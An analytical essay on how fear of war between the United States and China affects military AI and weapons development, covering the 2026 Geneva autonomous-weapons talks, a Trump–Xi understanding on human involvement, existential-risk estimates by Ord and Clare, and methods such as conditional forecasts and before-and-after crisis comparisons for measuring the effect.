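Commercial progress is the main alternative to fear of war as an explanation for advances in military AI. One way to test it is to look at government offices with no military role. In August 2025 Anthropic and the US government's purchasing agency agreed to offer a government version of Claude to all three branches of government, including the courts and Congress. Civilian officials and soldiers began using the same kinds of model at about the same time, so the Pentagon's adoption of chatbots can be explained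 without fear of war.

Fear can still affect how long the armed forces wait for new models. If the Pentagon cut its approval time from 12 months to one, soldiers would get each model 11 months sooner, however fast the companies improve them. But the gain cannot exceed the original delay unless the government can also make the companies develop models faster. Meeting Hegseth's 30-day target would therefore achieve most of the speedup possible with software the Pentagon buys ready-made.

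This limit does not apply to weapons with no civilian market, such as jet drones that fight alongside piloted fighters. Fear of China probably explains more about whether and when such aircraft are built. The small drones in Ukraine fall in between. Their motors, cameras and computers come from commercial products, but engineers wrote much of the targeting software because soldiers needed it.

Commercial progress may also add to governments' fear. When companies release better models every few months, an official can easily imagine that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage from one. The memorandum treats commercial innovation as both the source of American strength and the reason to move quickly.

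### The Geneva conference

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which hosts the talks on autonomous weapons, held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Before it opened, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the two countries looked set to resist.

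Opponents of a treaty blocked a mandate for one. The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, attributes the failure mainly to Russia.

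Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement because governments had at last agreed to draft something, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both assessments are reasonable. The experts can begin work on definitions and prohibitions, but any government that wants time to develop its weapons has at least two more years without new rules.

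The United States and Russia had already opposed a binding treaty before 2022, including at the previous review conference in 2021, so the tension since then does not fully explain the failure. Strong military powers may dislike limits on a promising technology even when they do not expect a war. The tension has probably made them less likely to change their minds.

Some officials describe their position in terms of fear. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. Only 35 of the 85 countries there signed a non-binding declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

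### The Trump–Xi understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Geneva conference. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". According to The Straits Times, he called the agreement one of the main achievements of Trump's trip and said it would not affect the competition for leadership in AI.

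The Chinese account is more general. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports Xi's view that the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, but does not mention military decisions. The Chinese summary of the talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. VOA found no written statement from either side that contained the agreement Bessent had described.

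The two accounts do not contradict each other, but a Chinese official could deny having accepted any particular limit on weapons. Bessent also did not say which actions are major or what a person must do to be "involved". A commander who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds is involved, and so was the officer in the bunker of the Soviet Perimeter system. Liao warned that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

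Even a vague understanding could help. In 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the new formula would extend the same idea to conventional war. Earlier in November, Bessent said the two governments also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September they had agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. Like the hotline set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis, this channel might prevent a misunderstanding.

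The three summits in 2026 also offer a test of how much fear drives these programmes. If fear is the main cause, better relations should eventually lead to smaller requests for autonomous weapons, longer tests or less urgent language in Pentagon orders. Hegseth announced his Autonomous Warfare Command within days of the September summit, which suggests that friendlier talk between the presidents had not yet changed the plans. But budgets and factories take years to adjust, and the better relations may not last that long.

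## Expert estimates and how to measure the effect

It may take years to see whether better relations between the United States and China slow any weapons programme. Meanwhile, researchers can ask specialists what they expect. Several published estimates concern great power war and catastrophe, but nobody seems to have estimated how much sooner countries develop a weapon when tension is high.

### Ord's tenth

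In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently destroys humanity's prospects, at about one in six over the next hundred years. He treated great power war as a risk factor, something that makes other catastrophes more likely, and guessed that it accounts for about a tenth of the total risk, or 1.7 percentage points. He put the risk from nuclear war itself at only 0.1 per cent, so most of the 1.7 points must come from other dangers, such as engineered diseases and AI.

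Ord asked how much the risk would fall if the great powers did not fight each other. It might fall by a different amount if they stopped fearing a war, since rivals can avoid fighting and still build tens of thousands of warheads, as they did in the Cold War. He also warned that his figures were meant only to "show the right order of magnitude". *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes this warning and adds that people may anchor on his numbers and shift their own estimates towards them.

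### Clare's model

In his 2022 model, Stephen Clare estimates the existential risk from great power war at 1 to 2 per cent by 2100. He noted that this was close to Ord's figure, but he already knew Ord's work, so the agreement is weak confirmation. More than 99 per cent of the risk in his model comes from future weapons, through the following steps.

| Step | Without a great power war | With a great power war |
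|---|---|---|
| States develop a transformative new weapon | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| They deploy it | 5–30% | 30–70% |
| Deployment causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

Multiplying one value from each range shows where his total comes from. If the chance of development is 60 per cent, a 15 per cent chance of deployment and a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe give a risk of 0.36 per cent in a century without a great power war. In a century with one, chances of 50 and 8 per cent give a risk of 2.4 per cent. Clare first estimated the chance of such a war at about 35 per cent, which makes the average risk 1.1 per cent. His later estimate of 45 per cent raises it to 1.3 per cent.

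Changing the other numbers affects the result much more. It ranges from about 0.03 per cent with the lowest figures for deployment and catastrophe to 5.4 per cent with the highest, roughly 160 times as much. Clare probably did not err in the same direction at every step, but he expected further research to change some of his probabilities by a factor of ten. Most of the uncertainty comes from the last step, because nobody can say much about how destructive a weapon would be if it has not been invented.

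The deployment figures compare a century with a war to a century without one, so they don't isolate the effect of fear. Clare also seems to count using a weapon as deployment, which is broader than putting it into service. A losing army may use a weapon it would otherwise have kept in storage, even if fear had no effect on the weapon's development. The 15 per cent estimate for a century without a war also doesn't separate tense centuries from calm ones. It could be an average of 20 per cent in tense centuries and 10 per cent in calm ones, or it could be 15 per cent in both.

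Clare gave the same range for development with or without a war, so his model includes no effect of war on development. It also counts anything that happens before 2100, regardless of when. If fear brought a weapon forward from 2070 to 2040, the chance that states develop it this century would stay the same.

In a 2023 article for 80,000 Hours, Clare put the chance that war directly does lasting damage to humanity's future this century at between 0.05 and 2 per cent. The range is wide partly because he tried two methods. Extrapolating from the death tolls of past wars gave a 1.5 per cent chance of extinction over a hundred years, which he thought too high. Adding up small risks from nuclear weapons, biological weapons, AI, conventional war and unknown future weapons gave 0.025 per cent.

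### Judging the direction but not the size

Kempkey and colleagues chose not to give numbers of this kind in their August 2026 paper. They asked whether wars involving smaller powers make three dangers worse: great power war, catastrophic terrorism and loss of control over AI. For each danger, they set out a chain of causes and, where the evidence allowed, broke it into factors that multiply together. They then judged whether smaller wars, combined with better AI, would raise or lower each factor.

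One way a small war could become a great power war is if the great powers take opposite sides, the conflict escalates, and attempts to calm it fail. If there were 40 smaller wars, with great powers on opposite sides in a quarter of them, escalation in a fifth of those, and diplomacy failing one time in twenty, the expected number of great power wars would be 0.1. If AI-generated disinformation made diplomacy fail twice as often, that number would double to 0.2. The superpowers backed opposite sides in dozens of Cold War conflicts without fighting each other directly, which Kempkey and colleagues attribute to successful crisis management rather than an absence of danger.

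A second chain covers how smaller wars affect relations in general, including through weapons testing. Kempkey and colleagues are almost certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. In Ukraine, software called Avengers flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, and they report that the war has shortened development cycles from years to months. They are much less sure that this makes a great power war more likely. AI might leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, but cheap drones have helped defenders in Ukraine by inflicting extremely heavy losses on armoured attacks. Much of the world's spending on autonomous systems may also have little to do with any particular small war.

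They use a scale from British intelligence for their verbal judgements, on which "likely" means a 55 to 75 per cent chance. They say these words describe their confidence in the direction of an effect, not its size, so "close to certain" could describe a war that brings AI targeting forward by a month or by ten years. They also often write "somewhat likely", which is not on the scale, so readers cannot turn it into a number.

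Kempkey and colleagues' finding about military AI concerns actual wars, but most of the countries that learn from a war are not fighting in it. A government that buys drones after watching Ukraine may have become more afraid of being attacked, or it may simply have learned that drones work. Estimating the effect of fear would require separating these two motives, which Kempkey and colleagues do not do.

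### Asking experts about two futures

A conditional forecast estimates how likely one event is if another happens. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), by the Forecasting Research Institute, collected such forecasts about human-caused epidemics. The median expert put the yearly chance of one that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems.

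Nobody appears to have published forecasts of when a weapon will enter service under different levels of tension between great powers. 80,000 Hours quotes forecasts from the website Metaculus, such as a June 2023 forecast of a 17 per cent chance of war between the United States and China before 2035, but these cover whether war will happen, not what governments will build because they expect it.

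Suppose researchers ask a panel of experts whether a country will put a certain autonomous weapon into service within five years. The experts give a 30 per cent chance if tension is high and 20 per cent if it is low. If the yearly chance stays constant, the cumulative chance under low tension would take about eight years to reach 30 per cent, so high tension seems to bring the weapon forward by about three years.

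This gap of ten percentage points can't be read as the effect of tension alone, because experts who learned that tension was high would also infer other things about the world. As Ord explained in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), an estimate of risk can change because people changed the risk or because they learned more about how large it already was. Climate policy reduced expected carbon emissions and so made extreme warming less likely. Better research into how strongly the climate responds to carbon also lowered the estimated chance of extreme warming, but didn't change the risk itself. A gap between two conditional forecasts can include both kinds of change.

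A technical breakthrough could produce the whole gap between an expert's estimates for high and low tension. Suppose a breakthrough in target recognition has an even chance of happening, and the weapon has a 40 per cent chance of deployment after a breakthrough and 10 per cent without one, whatever the level of tension. The breakthrough also raises tension by alarming the country's rivals, so it happens in two-thirds of tense futures but only one-third of calm ones. An expert who knew this would estimate a 30 per cent chance of deployment under high tension and 20 per cent under low tension, even though tension had no effect on deployment.

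Researchers can get closer to the real effect by also asking experts about the breakthrough. Suppose the experts expect a breakthrough in 60 per cent of tense futures and 40 per cent of calm ones, and give these chances of deployment.

| | High tension | Low tension |
|---|---|---|
| **With the breakthrough** | 42% | 35% |
| **Without it** | 12% | 10% |

These answers also produce overall forecasts of 30 and 20 per cent. But if the breakthrough is equally likely in both futures, the chances of deployment are 27 and 22.5 per cent. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 4.5, and the acceleration falls from three years to about 14 months.

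The researchers should also hold fixed other causes that come before the tension, such as the state of commercial AI. They should not hold budgets or testing rules fixed, because fear may speed up a weapon by changing them. They could also specify where the tension comes from. For example, if the question says that a crisis began when two warships collided by accident, the experts learn little about the weapon from the crisis itself.

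The panel would need a precise definition of high tension. It could call tension high if forecasters put the chance of war between the two countries within ten years above 25 per cent, and low if they put it below 10 per cent. This is close to Clare's measure, which was his own estimate of the chance of war. The breakthrough would still be a problem, because a frightening new weapon can also raise the estimated chance of war.

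Only one of the two futures, high tension or low tension, will happen, so nobody can check both forecasts for the same weapon. Researchers could compare how often deployment followed high and low tension across many weapons. But they would need about 300 weapons in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between deployment rates of 30 and 20 per cent, and far fewer exist of any one kind. Experts who agree about the effect of tension may therefore all be wrong, perhaps because they have read the same theories.

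### Before and after a crisis

An unexpected crisis gives researchers something closer to an experiment. In June 2020, 20 Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese soldiers died in a fight on the disputed border in the Himalayas. India soon let its armed forces use a faster procedure for urgent purchases. A researcher could compare Indian programmes meant for the border with similar ones meant for the navy, using only programmes that were under way before the fight.

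Suppose that testing and approval of the border weapons took 30 months before the crisis and 18 months after it, while the time for the naval weapons fell from 30 months to 26. The border programmes sped up by 12 months and the naval ones by four, so the crisis would account for eight months of the reduction. Without the naval programmes for comparison, the researcher would have attributed all 12 months to the crisis, including the four that came from general improvements in procurement.

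The calculation assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, which the researcher can partly check by looking at the years before the crisis. The estimate will also be wrong if the crisis affects the comparison group. If India moved engineers from ships to mountain drones, the naval programmes would slow down and the estimate of eight months would be too high. If the navy also hurried because it feared China, the estimate would be too low. Many emergency purchases are finished products, so a result from India might reflect deployment more than development.

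A study like this works best when the crisis was a surprise and unrelated to the weapons. The collision between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter in April 2001 would be a better choice than a crisis over a missile test. One crisis is only one case, but researchers could repeat the comparison for several countries and see whether the results agree.

Researchers could also track how a crisis changes experts' views. Ord wrote in his book that a war between great powers within the decade seemed almost unthinkable. Four years later, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he said that nuclear risk had risen and that warhead numbers would probably increase. But he gave no new figure for the risk, so nobody can tell how much the invasion changed his estimate. If a panel answered the same questions every six months, its first answers after a crisis would show how much its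 risk estimates had changed and whether it had new expectations about weapons.

### Records of tests and waivers

Better records would help test whether frightened governments lower their safety standards, the part of the claim with the least evidence. For each system, a defence ministry could record when testing began and ended, how many realistic trials took place, which requirements officials waived and which faults they knew about when the weapon entered service. It should also record serious faults that appear later. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board already has to decide on waivers every month, so counting them would take little extra work.

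Counts of waived test requirements can mislead. If officials waive a requirement for 6 of 20 systems in a calm year and 12 of 60 in a tense one, the number of waivers has doubled but the rate has fallen from 30 to 20 per cent. Waivers also differ in importance, since skipping a trial against jamming is more serious than skipping a paperwork review. Systems may be just as safe when test time halves if engineers have built better simulations. If the share of systems later found to have a serious fault that testing missed stays at 5 per cent, testing has probably become more efficient, but if it rises to 20 per cent, officials have probably cut testing too short.

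Armed forces will not publish a list of faults that an enemy could exploit. An independent auditor with access to the secret records could publish yearly totals without naming any system, though this would be hard in small countries with few programmes. The cuts to the Pentagon's testing office make even the American records less useful, because faults that nobody looks for will not be recorded.

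None of this would work well for biological weapons, since no government admits to making them. Conditional forecasts may be the only practical method for these weapons, but they would be uncertain because the experts cannot see the programmes they are asked about.

### Does faster mean more dangerous?

Even a good estimate of how much tension speeds up weapons development would not show whether tension raises the overall risk, because fear also increases spending on defences. Suppose that the chance of a dangerous weapon entering service is 20 per cent in a calm world and 30 per cent in a tense one. The overall danger would be the same if tension also improved defences enough to prevent a third of the disasters that would otherwise follow. But the weapon is also more likely to be used in a tense world. If tension doubles the chance of use, defences would have to prevent two-thirds of the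 disasters to keep the overall danger the same.

Some defences might be that good, at least against disease. In 2013 the Pentagon's research agency awarded Moderna up to $25 million to work on mRNA medicines, partly as protection against biological attack, and mRNA vaccines later worked against Covid-19. Ord points out that the fastest vaccine before the pandemic took ten years to develop, while several Covid vaccines were ready within a year. He is also hopeful about cleaner indoor air and about sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which can reveal a germ nobody has seen before. These methods work against both natural and engineered diseases and, in his view, do little to help an attacker.

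But governments do not reliably pay for such defences even when they have good reason to be afraid. Ord found that spending after Covid on protection against future pandemics was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. Tension can also make shared defences harder to build. Early warning of an epidemic depends on countries sharing samples and data, and a government that suspects its rival of making biological weapons may withhold them.

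Another possible benefit, which Clare raised, is that a divided world is less likely to make the same mistake everywhere. Covid might have killed more people if every country had copied the policy of one that handled it badly. Differences between countries are useful when others can copy whatever works best, but much less so when a single failure can harm everyone. If each secret programme has a 5 per cent chance of releasing a contagious germ, four independent programmes have about a 19 per cent chance of at least one release.

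Nuclear arsenals show how hard it is to work out the net effect. 80,000 Hours describes an argument that nuclear arsenals make wars between great powers less likely and smaller conflicts more likely. They also make the worst possible war far deadlier. If an arsenal halves the chance of a great power war but triples the expected deaths if one happens, overall expected deaths rise by half. If it instead cuts the chance by three-quarters, overall expected deaths fall by a quarter. Historians cannot say which is closer to the truth, because there has been no great power war since nuclear arsenals became large.

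If tension leads to war, the war could slow AI down. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and a war over the island could destroy the factories or cut off their supplies. If tension brought a military AI system forward by one year without a war, but also carried a 10 per cent chance of a war that delayed it by five years, the system would still arrive almost five months early on average. The delay might be shorter for armed forces than for everyone else, because a government at war could reserve the remaining chips for weapons. Researchers in many countries, including those working on AI safety and vaccines, would also lose colleagues, laboratories and funding.
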